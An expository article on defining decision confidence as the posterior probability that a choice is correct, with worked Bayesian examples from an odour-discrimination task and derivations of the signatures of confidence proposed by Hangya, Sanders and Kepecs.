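# Confidence as the posterior probability of being correct: the definition and its tests in animals and people

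## Noisy evidence, choices and Bayes' rule

Decision confidence is how strongly someone believes that a choice they have just made is correct. A radiologist who has judged a shadow on a scan harmless may be nearly certain or only leaning that way, and this affects whether they look again, ask a colleague or move on to the next patient. Psychologists have collected confidence ratings since the 1880s. In this century neuroscientists have also looked for confidence in rats and monkeys, which cannot describe what they feel, so they needed a definition that does not depend on self-report.

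Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, distinguish two uses of the word "confidence". Psychologists use it for a feeling, usually attributed to the mind's monitoring of its own contents, while in mathematics it means the estimated probability that a chosen hypothesis is true. Many researchers now hold that the feeling reflects this probability, so that confidence in a decision is the posterior probability that the chosen option is correct, given the evidence the decider has. Researchers still dispute whether people and animals compute such a probability, but they mostly argue about variations on one simple model of a choice.

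### A sniff and a choice

Suppose an observer, a person or a rat, sniffs a mixture of two odours, A and B, and has to judge whether it is mostly A or mostly B. The experimenter changes the proportions from trial to trial. A mixture of 90% A and 10% B is easy to judge, while one of 52% A and 48% B is very hard.

Call the make-up of the mixture the stimulus, s, and measure it on a scale whose zero is the even mixture. Positive values then mean more A and negative values more B, so the sign of s fixes the right answer and its distance from zero fixes how easy the trial is. The observer has no direct access to s, only to the internal evidence, x, which is a reading of the stimulus with random error in it:

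x = s + noise

The noise averages zero over many trials, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how far x typically falls from s. If the observer sniffs the same mixture ten times, x takes ten different values scattered around s. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016) call x the percept in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*. Other authors call it the decision variable, the measurement or the observation.

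Most models assume that the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1884), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow argued that an impression reaches the brain by a complicated route, liable to small accidents at every step. The sum of very many small accidents follows the normal curve, and so, roughly, did the errors they counted in their own judgements of pressure on a fingertip.

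The observer then answers A if x is above zero and B if it is below, and makes an error when noise moves x to the wrong side. Weak stimuli produce more errors because the bell curves for the two answers overlap more when both stimuli lie close to the boundary, as Urai, Braun and Donner (2017) explain in *Pupil-linked arousal is driven by decision uncertainty and alters serial choice bias*. The error rate depends only on the size of s relative to the noise, so it is convenient to measure everything in units of σ. For example, x falls below zero on 31% of sniffs when the mixture is at s = 0.5σ and on about 2% when it is at s = 2σ.

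In this model, x is the only source of randomness. The observer never presses the wrong button through inattention and has no bias toward either side. These assumptions don't hold exactly for real observers, but they simplify the arithmetic. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019) call this model, together with its calculation of confidence, the standard model in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*.

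### From a reading to a probability

Given a reading x, what should the observer believe about the mixture? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to follow in an experiment with only two mixtures, one at s = +σ (mostly A) and one at s = −σ (mostly B). Before the sniff, each mixture has some probability of turning up, the prior. Each mixture also makes the reading x more or less probable, and this is the likelihood. The rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each mixture after the sniff:

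P(A | x) = P(x | A) P(A) / ( P(x | A) P(A) + P(x | B) P(B) )

The upright bar means "given". Suppose the reading is x = 0.5σ, which is half a standard deviation from the mostly-A mixture and one and a half from the mostly-B mixture. The normal curve's height is 0.352 at the first distance and 0.130 at the second, so the reading is about 2.7 times as likely under A as under B. If the two mixtures are equally common, the priors cancel and the posterior for A is 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.130), or 0.73. The observer should answer A, and will be right on 73% of the trials that yield this reading. Fleming and Daw use the same arrangement, with two possible states of the world and equal priors, as the simplest model in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017).

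If four out of five mixtures are mostly B and the observer knows this, the reading still favours A by 2.7 to 1, but the prior favours B by 4 to 1, so the posterior for A drops to 0.40. B is now the better answer, even though x lies on the A side of the boundary. Choosing by the sign of x is therefore the best policy only when the two answers are equally common and their stimuli mirror each other, as in many laboratory tasks.

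Some models use the logarithm of the ratio between the two posteriors instead of the probability itself. *Modality independent or modality specific?* (2023), a study of confidence in judgments about sights and sounds, explains that the logarithm has no upper limit, so it allows for larger differences in confidence when probabilities are close to 1.

### Many mixtures, equally likely

Most experiments use more than two levels of difficulty. Let every value of s over a wide range be equally likely, and let the observer know this and know σ. Since the prior is flat, it favours no mixture over any other, and the posterior for s has the same shape as the likelihood. That shape is a bell of width σ centred on x, because a mixture is a good candidate for having produced the reading to the extent that it lies close to it. The mixture is mostly A if s is above zero. So the probability that A is right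 equals the share of the bell's area that lies above zero, and this share is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. When x is negative the observer answers B, and by symmetry the probability that B is right is Φ(−x/σ). One formula covers both cases:

P(choice correct | x) = Φ(|x| / σ)

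The formula gives 0.50 at x = 0, which is a pure guess. It gives 0.69 at x = 0.5σ, 0.84 at x = σ and 0.98 at x = 2σ. Hangya and colleagues prove that the same result holds for any symmetric noise, with the cumulative distribution of that noise in place of Φ.

A posterior probability always depends on which stimuli the observer considers possible. The reading x = 0.5σ gave a probability of 0.73 of being correct in the experiment with two mixtures, but it gives 0.69 here with the same noise. In the first experiment every mixture lay a full σ from the boundary, whereas in the second a reading of 0.5σ may well come from a nearly even mixture slightly on the B side. The width of the range also matters. If the mixtures run only from −σ to +σ, a reading of 2σ gives a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.98, because the strong mixtures that would best account for such a reading never occur.

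### The experimenter's side

The experimenter sets s and records the answer, but never sees x. What the experimenter can do is present each mixture many times and plot how often the observer answers A. This plot is the psychometric function, and in the model it has the form

P(answer A | s) = Φ(s / σ)

The probability of choosing A rises in an S-shape from near 0 for strongly B mixtures to near 1 for strongly A ones. Less noise makes the curve steeper, so the curve can be used to estimate σ. Sanders and colleagues estimated each person's noise this way in a task where people judged which ear was receiving the faster train of clicks. The rates ranged from 50 clicks a second in each ear to 65 in one and 35 in the other, which took accuracy from chance to nearly perfect. Measured curves can also show errors that the model leaves out. Urai and colleagues interpreted a sideways shift of the curve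 as a bias towards one answer, and a gap between its ends and 0 or 1 as lapses, which are errors unrelated to the strength of the stimulus.

Accuracy on a given mixture is Φ(|s|/σ), so it depends only on how far the mixture lies from even. Researchers call the ease of a trial its discriminability. In the odour task, |s| measures discriminability, but other tasks have no such obvious scale. Hangya and colleagues therefore define discriminability as any quantity that is higher exactly when the expected share of correct answers is higher. When the question was which of two countries has more people, Sanders and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the populations. The lowest point on every such scale is the neutral trial, here the even mixture with s = 0, where the stimulus favours neither answer and the observer is right half the time on average.

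The formulas Φ(|s|/σ) and Φ(|x|/σ) are easy to confuse. The first is the accuracy an experimenter measures over many presentations of one stimulus. The second is the probability of being correct that an observer can calculate from one reading on a single trial. Most puzzles about confidence come from this difference.

The experimenter finds that the observer is right on 69% of the trials with the mixture at s = 0.5σ, but the observer does not know that these trials belong together. On about one in six of them, the noise pushes x beyond 1.5σ, and the observer puts the chance of being right at 0.93 or higher. On another, the noise is −σ, so x is −0.5σ and the observer wrongly answers B with a calculated probability of 0.69. The calculation is still correct, because across all mixtures in the experiment, B is the right answer on 69% of the trials where x is −0.5σ. This trial is among the other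 31%, but only someone who knows s could tell.

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, worked out how much an observer's belief and performance can differ even when the observer has a perfect model of the task. They compared the observer's average belief that an option is correct, on trials where the observer chooses it, with the accuracy that an experimenter measures on trials where that option is correct. The two are equal only if the observer chooses the option as often as it is correct.

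Their illustration uses two three-sided coins, one fair and one biased. The experimenter throws one of the coins, and the observer sees the outcome and guesses which coin it was. Each coin is thrown on half the trials, but the best strategy in their example picks the first coin on over 83% of trials. The observer's average belief when picking that coin is therefore only about six-tenths of the accuracy measured on the trials where it was thrown.

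In the odour task, the symmetry between A and B removes this mismatch, but belief and accuracy differ again once the experimenter sorts trials by difficulty, as plotting a psychometric function requires. Timing the response helps a little, because in models where evidence builds up until it reaches a bound, the experimenter can partly infer the internal evidence from the decision time.

### Recording confidence

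A confidence report is a more direct source of such knowledge. Two trials with the same mixture can yield very different readings, and Hangya and colleagues note that the experimenter can learn something about those readings from the report.

The oldest way to measure confidence is to ask for a rating. Peirce and Jastrow marked each of their pressure judgements from 0 to 3, and Peirce was wrong on 38% of the judgements he marked 0 and 3% of those he marked 3. They proposed that the average mark rises in proportion to the logarithm of the odds of being right. Modern scales are similar. Sanders and colleagues had people rate their confidence from 1, a random guess, to 5. They did not ask for a probability because stated probabilities bring their own calibration problems. Adler and Ma, in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (2018), had people give their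 answer and a four-point rating with a single button press, partly so that no information arriving after the choice could influence the rating.

Bets are the main alternative, and they also work with animals. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review an experiment in which monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. On some trials the monkeys could decline to answer and take a smaller but certain reward, and they did so more often when the motion was weak or ambiguous. In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025), people placed bets on individual trials about the location or pitch of sounds. A bet gives the observer a reason to be honest, but its size also depends on the observer's willingness to take risks, which is why Sanders and colleagues avoided bets.

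Another drawback of a sure option is that it sorts trials into only two groups, taken and declined. Kepecs and Mainen (2012), in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, argue that behaviour can stand in for self-report in trained animals. They prefer wagers with a continuous measure, such as how long a rat will wait for a reward that comes only if its choice was right.

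## What it means to define confidence as the probability of being correct

Before anyone can compare a person's rating with a rat's waiting time, they need to say what both are supposed to measure. Hangya and colleagues do so with one formula:

c = P(choice correct | x, choice)

Here c is confidence, and x is again the internal evidence on that trial. The new term, "choice", is the answer the observer gave, and the probability is now conditional on both x and that choice.

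The formula for confidence needs to include the choice when choices are partly random. In the standard model, the observer answers A whenever x is above zero, so x determines the choice and the formula can leave it out. In the experiment with two equally common mixtures, a reading of 0.5σ made A 73% probable. Suppose the observer matches choices to these odds, answering A on 73% of the trials with this reading and B on the rest. Confidence should then be 0.73 after an A and 0.27 after a B. Without the choice, the formula would give 0.61 on all these trials, which is the overall share of right answers but is too low after an A and too high after a B.

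Under this definition, confidence can be lower than 0.5. This can happen when someone's finger slips onto the wrong button and they realize at once that the answer is probably wrong. An observer who always chooses the more probable of two options has confidence of at least 0.5, since that option has at least a 0.5 probability of being correct.

Hangya and colleagues wanted to assume as little as possible, so they allowed noise of any shape, readings that consist of several quantities, and more than two answers. They also did not specify how the observer arrives at c.

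### Confidence and certainty

In everyday English, "confident" and "certain" mean nearly the same thing. In *Confidence and certainty*, Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016) propose using "confidence" only for the probability that a decision or proposition is correct given the evidence, and "certainty" for every other probability distribution in the brain.

Pouget and colleagues give the example of a driver at night who must swerve left or right because the car in front has braked. The driver's eyes and the balance organs of the inner ear both provide noisy information about the direction of travel. The brain could hold one probability distribution over directions based on vision, another based on balance and a third that combines them, as well as the probabilities that left or right is the better way to swerve. Each of these has its own degree of certainty, which Pouget and colleagues suggest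 measuring by the inverse of the variance for a continuous quantity such as direction. None of them depends on a decision, whereas confidence refers to a choice, even if the driver makes it silently.

In the odour task, certainty about the mixture and confidence in the answer can each change while the other stays the same. When all mixtures are equally likely, the posterior for the mixture is equally wide wherever the reading falls, so certainty about the mixture is the same on every trial, but confidence in the answer rises with the distance of the reading from zero. If a cold doubles the observer's noise, a reading twice as far from zero as before gives the same confidence, because confidence depends only on the ratio of x to σ, while certainty about the mixture drops to a quarter because the variance is four times as large.

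Pouget and colleagues also apply their definition to general knowledge. Being confident that Nigeria is the most populous African country means giving a high probability to that proposition being correct. The definition is harder to apply to estimates on a continuous scale, because the probability that an estimate of a direction, for example, is exactly right is zero. For such estimates, Pouget and colleagues suggest using the range around the estimate that contains the true value with some fixed probability, such as 95%. The width of this range is closely related to the variance of the posterior, so confidence and certainty are especially easy to confuse for continuous estimates.

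Pouget and colleagues argue that a brain that already has the full distribution would still compute confidence because many tasks need only this one number, especially when a later decision depends on an earlier one. For example, a bet that pays ten coins for a right answer is worth six coins on average at a confidence of 0.6, however the remaining 0.4 is divided among the other answers. Similarly, a rat deciding how long to wait for a delayed reward needs only the probability that its choice was right.

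Confidence also has a role in learning from feedback. Suppose a learner is unsure how much weight to give each feature of an image when choosing an answer. After a right answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the weights that would have made the learner more confident in that answer, and after a wrong answer it raises the probability of those that would have made the learner less confident.

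If new evidence arrives after the choice, a single number is not enough, because the observer has to update the whole distribution, including the probabilities of the rejected answers. Pouget and colleagues speculate that confidence might still serve as a simpler substitute when the full distribution is too hard to learn or store.

Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, use the word "confidence" more broadly, treating uncertainty and confidence as two forms of one concept. They call the information carried by a whole distribution "distributional confidence", and any single number extracted from it "summary confidence". By their definition, the precision of an estimated direction is summary confidence, but Pouget and colleagues would call it certainty. Both groups count the probability that a choice is correct as confidence.

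### From a yardstick to a theory

Hangya and colleagues cite psychologists of the 1970s to 1990s for the link between confidence and conditional probability. Much of that work reported how badly people's judgements follow conditional probability. In *Subjective Probability* (1972), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles the population it comes from. Sample size does not affect this resemblance, and they found that it had little or no effect on people's judgements, although it should have a large effect under Bayes' rule.

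Ferrell and McGoey's *A Model of Calibration for Subjective Probabilities* (1980) was closer to the odour task. In their model, a person divides the range of internal evidence into bands and states a probability for each. The person's calibration then depends on where the divisions lie.

Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Three heads in three throws and ten heads in seventeen throws are equally good evidence that the coin favours heads, because both samples have three more heads than tails and so give a posterior of 0.77. The run of three looks more convincing because every throw came up heads. Griffin and Tversky hypothesised that people rely too much on strength (here, the proportion of heads) and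 too little on weight (the number of throws). An observer in the odour task would make a similar mistake by basing confidence on the size of x and ignoring the noise.

Kahneman, Tversky and Griffin used the posterior probability as a standard for judging people's confidence, and people did not meet it. Neuroscientists later proposed that the brain might compute this probability. Meyniel and colleagues argue for this view, starting from the ordinary use of "confidence" to express a degree of belief. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief. They add that the older psychological definitions rely on words such as "feeling" and "thought", which are hard to translate into neuroscience.

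This is mostly a recommendation about words, but their stronger argument starts from behaviour. When people judge the tilt of a bar by sight and touch together, they weight each sense roughly according to its reliability, so the brain must carry some information about its own uncertainty. An observer could use that information for both the choice and the confidence. With two options, one way is to compute the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The sign gives the choice and the size gives the confidence. For the reading of 0.5σ in the two-mixture experiment, the logarithm is +1, so the answer is A, with a probability of 0.73 of being correct.

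People often misjudge probabilities, and Meyniel and colleagues suggest that these errors arise when the brain reduces a distribution to a single number. The right way to scale this number may differ from task to task, and people may need feedback to learn it. People may also use a sound shortcut outside the conditions in which it works. For example, the time a decision takes is a good guide to its accuracy under some conditions, one of which is that the quality of the evidence stays constant.

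These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute. If every departure from the probability can count as an approximation to it, almost any set of confidence reports fits the theory. In 2015, Meyniel and colleagues also acknowledged that the main theories of how neurons encode whole probability distributions still lacked empirical confirmation.

### A definition, a norm and a hypothesis

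The sentence "confidence is the probability of being correct" can express three different claims, and evidence bears on them differently.

Pouget and colleagues propose defining confidence as the probability of being correct, and a definition can be more or less useful but not true or false. They think this one is useful because a confidence rating from 1 to 5 is hard to interpret without it. Context and framing affect ratings, so a brain signal that rises and falls with the ratings may reflect something other than confidence.

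The definition can also be a norm. Hangya and colleagues present it this way, as a model of how an observer ought to compute confidence. An observer who wants to earn the most from bets or waiting should act on c, because no other number computed from the same reading would do better on average. Experiments on people cannot refute this norm. If someone bets in another way, the norm implies that they lose money over time.

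Finally, the definition can be a hypothesis about what people and animals report, known as the Bayesian confidence hypothesis. Li and Ma, in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (2020), call it the leading theory of confidence. Adler and Ma state it in a testable form, in which the reading influences the report only through the logarithm of the posterior ratio.

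The hypothesis rules out a consistent difference in ratings between trials with the same posterior. It does not require people to state correct probabilities. They may set the boundary between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4 wherever they like, as long as they apply it to the posterior. For the observer with a cold, on a scale where the normal noise is 1, a reading of 1 in good health and a reading of 2 with the cold both give a probability of 0.84, so both should receive the same ratings on average. Someone who judged by the size of the reading alone would rate the second trial higher.

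Adler and Ma object to simply defining confidence as the probability of being correct. People with no training can answer sensibly when an experimenter asks how confident they are, so the word already means something to them. Experiments are needed to find out whether that meaning matches the Bayesian one.

In their own experiments, they therefore asked people only to report their confidence as accurately as possible, from "very low" to "very high". They did not assign a range of probabilities to each button or pay people according to a rule that rewards accurate probabilities, because either would have trained people to use a particular model of confidence. They also withheld feedback during the test trials of their main experiment, because people might simply have learned from it how often they were right for each kind of stimulus.

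Other researchers explicitly or implicitly ask people for the probability that they are correct, which tests something slightly different. People who fail to report this probability when told to are poor at estimating it. If their reports differ from it without that instruction, their ordinary sense of confidence may concern something else. Likewise, a Bayesian result under instructions would not show what people mean by "confidence" when nobody has defined it for them.

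The difference between definition and hypothesis also matters for brain research. According to Li and Ma, neurophysiologists count a brain region as representing confidence if its activity correlates with the probability that the decision is correct. Such a region does represent confidence by definition, but if the hypothesis is false, its activity may have little to do with the confidence people report. Pouget and colleagues accept the related risk that an animal might compute confidence differently from the researcher's model, so the researcher could miss the neurons that carry it.

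### The observer's probabilities and the true ones

Hangya and colleagues use the true probabilities in their mathematics, though the formula for c does not specify whose probabilities to use. To illustrate their results, they simulated ten billion trials, sorted the readings into 200 narrow bins, and set the confidence for each reading to the share of correct choices in its bin. Confidence defined this way must match accuracy.

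A real observer relies on beliefs about the noise and about how common each stimulus is, and these beliefs may be wrong. Suppose all mixtures are equally likely, and an observer thinks the noise is half its true size. At a reading of x = σ, the true probability of being correct is 0.84, but the observer calculates 0.98, and so is overconfident despite applying Bayes' rule correctly. The wrong belief doesn't change the observer's choices, because they depend only on the sign of x.

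A mistaken prior can cause worse errors. If four out of five mixtures in the two-mixture experiment are mostly B, an observer who believes both kinds are equally common still answers A at a reading of 0.5σ. The observer has a confidence of 0.73 but is wrong on most of these trials.

Poor calibration does not refute the Bayesian confidence hypothesis. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, asked when people whose probabilities are consistent with one another should expect to be calibrated. They should always expect it if they learn the outcome of each event before judging the next. Without feedback, they should expect it only under a further condition. For example, an observer who misjudges the noise will repeat the error on every trial if no feedback corrects it.

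Allowing for mistaken beliefs makes the hypothesis more realistic but harder to test, because a modeller who can freely choose the observer's beliefs can fit many patterns of reports. One safeguard is to require the same beliefs to account for both choices and confidence under many conditions. Adler and Ma fitted one Bayesian model in which people could be wrong about how widely the stimuli in each category varied, and another in which they could be wrong about the noise in their own readings. Each allowance improved the fit, but a non-Bayesian model still fit better.

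### Does the brain use Bayes' rule?

A Bayesian model can fit someone's reports very well even if the person's brain doesn't calculate likelihoods and multiply them by priors. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), argue that inferring the calculation from the fit confuses two levels of explanation and that this confusion has stalled the debate over whether cognition is Bayesian.

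They use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a mental ability. The computational level describes the problem to be solved, the algorithmic level the steps that solve it, and the implementational level the neural machinery that carries out those steps. For speech, the problem is to recognise a spoken word, the steps weigh and combine features of the sound, and the machinery is circuits in the auditory cortex. A description at one level does not determine the description at the next, because different algorithms can solve the same problem.

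Researchers who call cognition Bayesian often mean this at the computational level, as a framework for explaining why the mind behaves as it does. Experiments can hardly refute such a framework, so Xue and Rahnev propose to test the narrower claim that the algorithms of cognition explicitly use Bayes' rule. They call this the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. A model still counts as explicit-Bayes if its priors or its estimates of the rewards are wrong. Some models that their designers regard as Bayesian do not count, including certain models that draw random samples instead of applying the rule.

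Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing how well different models fit the data. When someone judges whether a brief image belongs to category A or B, an explicit-Bayes model applies Bayes' rule to the internal evidence, while a rival model only compares the strength of that evidence with a threshold. If the best-fitting model applies Bayes' rule, the result supports the hypothesis for that task. Otherwise, it counts against the hypothesis. If the models make identical predictions, a better experiment is needed to distinguish them.

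How well an experiment can tell models of confidence apart depends largely on its design. Xue and Rahnev suggest a simple task, judging the tilt of a striped patch, with four different priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast. The 64 combinations should be enough to distinguish the few plausible models, but the result would still depend on which models the researchers thought to include.

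Xue and Rahnev see confidence as a particularly promising test case because researchers often ask participants for probabilities, which Bayes' rule produces. They treat the Bayesian confidence hypothesis as the explicit-Bayes hypothesis applied to confidence, and they consider the model comparisons so far preliminary evidence against it. But Adler and Ma's version of the Bayesian confidence hypothesis differs slightly from the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. It concerns how reports depend on the reading, and an observer could satisfy it without applying Bayes' rule.

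A rat that has sniffed thousands of mixtures, for instance, could have learned from its rewards how often it is right after each kind of reading. It could then look up the stored value and wait as long as c warrants. The explicit-Bayes hypothesis would be false for this rat, but the computational account would still explain why the stored values are useful and what they should be. For this reason, Xue and Rahnev argue that even repeated failures of the explicit-Bayes hypothesis would not refute Bayesian models at the computational level. Researchers would have to treat those models as norms or abstract descriptions of cognition, and look elsewhere for the algorithm.

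## Four patterns the definition predicts, and why

Experimenters never see x, so to test whether a rating, a bet or a waiting time follows c, they need to know how c should relate to the stimulus, the answer and whether the answer was right, all of which they can record. Hangya and colleagues proved four such relations and called them signatures of decision confidence. Sanders (2013) had already presented three of them, with derivations by Hangya, in a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, *A computational framework for understanding decision confidence*.

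Each pattern follows from the definition together with some assumptions about the task. If the assumptions hold and a measure lacks the pattern, the measure is not the posterior probability. A measure that shows the pattern may still be something else, because other quantities, including the p-values of ordinary statistical tests, can produce the same patterns. Sanders left open how specific the patterns are to confidence.

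Most of the examples below use the odour task, with noise σ = 1 and every mixture over a wide range equally likely. Confidence is then Φ(|x|), so a reading of 1 or −1 gives a confidence of 0.84.

### Confidence equals accuracy

Among all the choices an observer makes with a confidence of c, a share c is correct. For example, a confidence of 0.84 comes from two combinations of reading and choice: x = 1 with the answer A, and x = −1 with the answer B. By the definition of confidence, the observer is right on 84% of the trials with each combination, and therefore on 84% of all these trials together, however often each combination occurs.

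The general proof is the same argument with any number of combinations. Let the index i run over every combination of reading and choice that leads to confidence c. Then

P(correct | c) = Σ P(correct | xᵢ, choiceᵢ) P(xᵢ, choiceᵢ) / Σ P(xᵢ, choiceᵢ)

Every term P(correct | xᵢ, choiceᵢ) equals c, so c can move outside the sum in the numerator. The remaining sum equals the denominator, so the fraction equals c. For continuous readings, integrals replace the sums.

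This result requires only that the observer's probabilities are the true ones. The noise can have any shape, some stimuli can be more common than others, and the observer can choose at random or even pick the less likely option. In the two-mixture experiment, the observer who matched choices to the odds sometimes had a confidence of 0.27, and was right on 27% of the choices made with that confidence.

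But the equality is a weak test when people report confidence on a scale such as 1 to 5. These ratings are not probabilities, so an experimenter can only check that accuracy rises with the rating. Almost any sensible measure of confidence passes this check, as Peirce's confidence ratings did in 1884.

### Three-quarters on neutral trials

Hangya and colleagues proved that when the mixture is exactly even, the observer's average confidence is 0.75, even though the observer is right only half the time.

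On these trials x is entirely noise, but the observer cannot tell. A reading of 1 produces a confidence of 0.84 whether the mixture is even or mostly A. A reading of exactly zero would give 0.50, and every other reading gives more.

The average confidence is exactly 0.75 because Φ(x) is the percentile of the reading within the noise distribution. On neutral trials the reading is pure noise, so all percentiles are equally common, and a tenth of the readings fall in each tenth of the distribution. The observer answers A when the reading is in the upper half, with a confidence equal to the percentile, and B when it is in the lower half, with a confidence of one minus the percentile. Confidence is therefore spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, and its average is the midpoint. On one neutral trial in ten, the observer is more than 95% confident in an answer that has only a 50% chance of being correct.

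The same argument works for any symmetric noise. Write f for the height of the noise distribution and F for its cumulative distribution, so that confidence is F(|x|). The two halves of the distribution contribute equally, and the average is

mean c = 2 ∫ f(t) F(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

Since f is the slope of F, the integral of f times F is F²/2. F rises from 1/2 at t = 0 to 1 at infinity, so the integral equals 1/2 − 1/8, or 3/8, and twice this is 3/4. Hangya and colleagues get 3/8 from a longer calculation that uses a double integral.

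Their theorem assumes that the noise is symmetric and centred on the stimulus, that the stimuli are uniformly distributed, and that the reading determines the choice. The last assumption matters because an observer who picked A or B by tossing a coin would choose the less probable answer as often as the more probable one, so average confidence would be 0.50 on neutral trials and on all others.

The assumption of uniform stimuli is the most demanding, because it is what makes confidence equal to F(|x|). If the mixtures run only from −σ to +σ and the observer knows it, a strong reading justifies less confidence, and average confidence on neutral trials drops to 0.66. In the experiment with two mixtures at −σ and +σ, average confidence would be 0.78 on an even mixture added without the observer's knowledge. Hangya and colleagues argue that stimuli are close enough to uniform in many experiments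 that mix several levels of difficulty. Even so, a measured average of 0.70 would not refute the Bayesian definition until someone had calculated the average it predicts for that experiment's stimuli. The prediction also applies only to confidence measured on a probability scale, which excludes most ratings and all waiting times.

### The folded X

The next signature appears when the experimenter sorts trials by both difficulty and outcome. The table gives the averages for the odour task with uniform stimuli and σ = 1.

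| Stimulus (s) | Accuracy | Mean confidence, correct answers | Mean confidence, errors | Mean confidence, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

On neutral trials neither answer is really correct, so the experimenter has to designate one at random, and correct answers and errors have the same average confidence. As the mixtures get easier, confidence rises on correct answers and falls on errors. (Accuracy and confidence on correct answers agree at s = 1 only by coincidence.)

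In a plot of mean confidence against the mixture, from strongly B to strongly A, the line for answer A rises and the line for answer B falls. They cross at the even mixture and form an X. Folding the plot at the even mixture leaves one rising line for correct answers and one falling line for errors.

Most people would expect the rising arm, because a stronger stimulus tends to produce a stronger reading. The falling arm is more surprising, because the observer is least confident in errors about the easiest mixtures even though, in this model, it never learns that those mixtures were easy.

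An error on an easy trial nearly always comes from weak evidence, which gives low confidence, because the noise is rarely much larger than the error requires. With the mixture at s = 2, the observer answers B only if the noise is below −2. Noise that large is rare, and noise below −3 is much rarer, so most readings that cross the boundary land just beyond it. On average, the readings that cause errors lie 0.80 beyond the boundary on neutral trials, 0.53 at s = 1 and 0.37 at s = 2. Readings more than 1 beyond the boundary account for 32% of errors on neutral trials, 14% at s = 1 and 6% at s = 2.

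This depends on how quickly the tails of the noise distribution thin out. With double-exponential noise, which produces extreme values more often than normal noise does, the readings that cross the boundary spread equally far past it at every stimulus strength. Confidence on errors would then stay at 0.75 for every mixture.

Hangya and colleagues wanted a proof that did not rely on one type of noise, so they made two general assumptions. One, belief independence, is that the same reading and choice give the same confidence at every level of discriminability. This holds in the odour task because the observer applies Φ(|x|) to every reading, whatever the mixture. It would not hold if the experimenter presented all the hard mixtures in one block and the easy ones in another, because the observer could then learn how hard the current trials were. Hangya and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem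 to experiments that mix the difficulties in random order.

Their other assumption, percept monotonicity, is that as trials get easier, errors come steadily more often from readings that give low confidence, and correct answers come steadily more often from readings that give high confidence.

For the proof, take errors at two levels of difficulty. Let p(c) be the distribution of confidence among errors on the harder trials and q(c) the distribution among errors on the easier ones. By percept monotonicity there is some value c* below which q is larger and above which p is at least as large. The difference between the two averages is

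mean c (harder) − mean c (easier) = ∫ (c − c*) (p(c) − q(c)) dc

Subtracting c* inside the integral doesn't change its value, because p and q each have a total area of 1. Below c*, both factors are negative, so their product is positive. Above c*, neither factor is negative, so their product is at least zero. The integral is therefore positive, which means that errors on the harder trials have the higher average confidence. The same steps with the signs reversed show that confidence on correct answers rises as trials get easier.

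Normal noise satisfies the proof's condition. The ratio of a reading's frequency among errors at s = 2 to its frequency among errors at s = 1 falls by a factor of 2.7 with each unit further beyond the boundary. The distribution for s = 2 therefore starts above the one for s = 1 and crosses it once.

Hangya and colleagues word the assumption more strictly than this, requiring the frequency of every confidence level to change in only one direction as discriminability rises. Normal noise violates that version. Among correct answers, for instance, readings close to 1 become more common between s = 0 and s = 0.5 and then rarer. The theorem still holds despite this flaw in the wording, because a single crossing between any two levels of difficulty is enough. But even a single crossing is not guaranteed for every Bayesian observer, and it can fail when the same stimulus can belong to either category.

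### Sorting equally difficult trials by confidence

The psychometric function gives the accuracy for each mixture. Hangya and colleagues also proved that confidence improves on this prediction. For any given discriminability, high-confidence choices are at least as accurate as low-confidence ones, wherever one draws the line between high and low.

Suppose the line between high and low confidence is at 0.80, as in their simulation. At s = 1, where overall accuracy is 84%, the observer is right on 94.5% of the high-confidence choices and 69% of the low-confidence ones. At s = 2, the figures are 99.7% and 83%. On neutral trials both are 50%, because no reading can help when neither answer is right. The psychometric function therefore splits into a steeper curve for high confidence and a shallower one for low confidence, and the two meet at the neutral point.

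The reason is that, even when the difficulty is fixed, a larger reading is more likely to lie on the correct side. If the mixture is at either +s or −s, a reading of size |x| comes from the side it points to with odds of

e^(2|s||x|/σ²) to 1

With s = 1 and σ = 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for a reading of 0.5 and about 55 to 1 for a reading of 2. The first figure is the same as in the experiment with two mixtures, because holding the difficulty fixed leaves only two possible stimuli.

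This signature helps rule out the possibility that a rat waits longer after easy mixtures only because they smell stronger or more distinctive, regardless of what it perceived on a given trial. If that were so, waiting times would still rise with accuracy across the experiment. But among trials with the same mixture, choices followed by long waits would be correct no more often than those followed by short waits. The folded X would also be missing, because waiting times would be the same for errors and correct choices. Sanders found more generally that measures without information about the observer's internal evidence do not resemble the predicted patterns.

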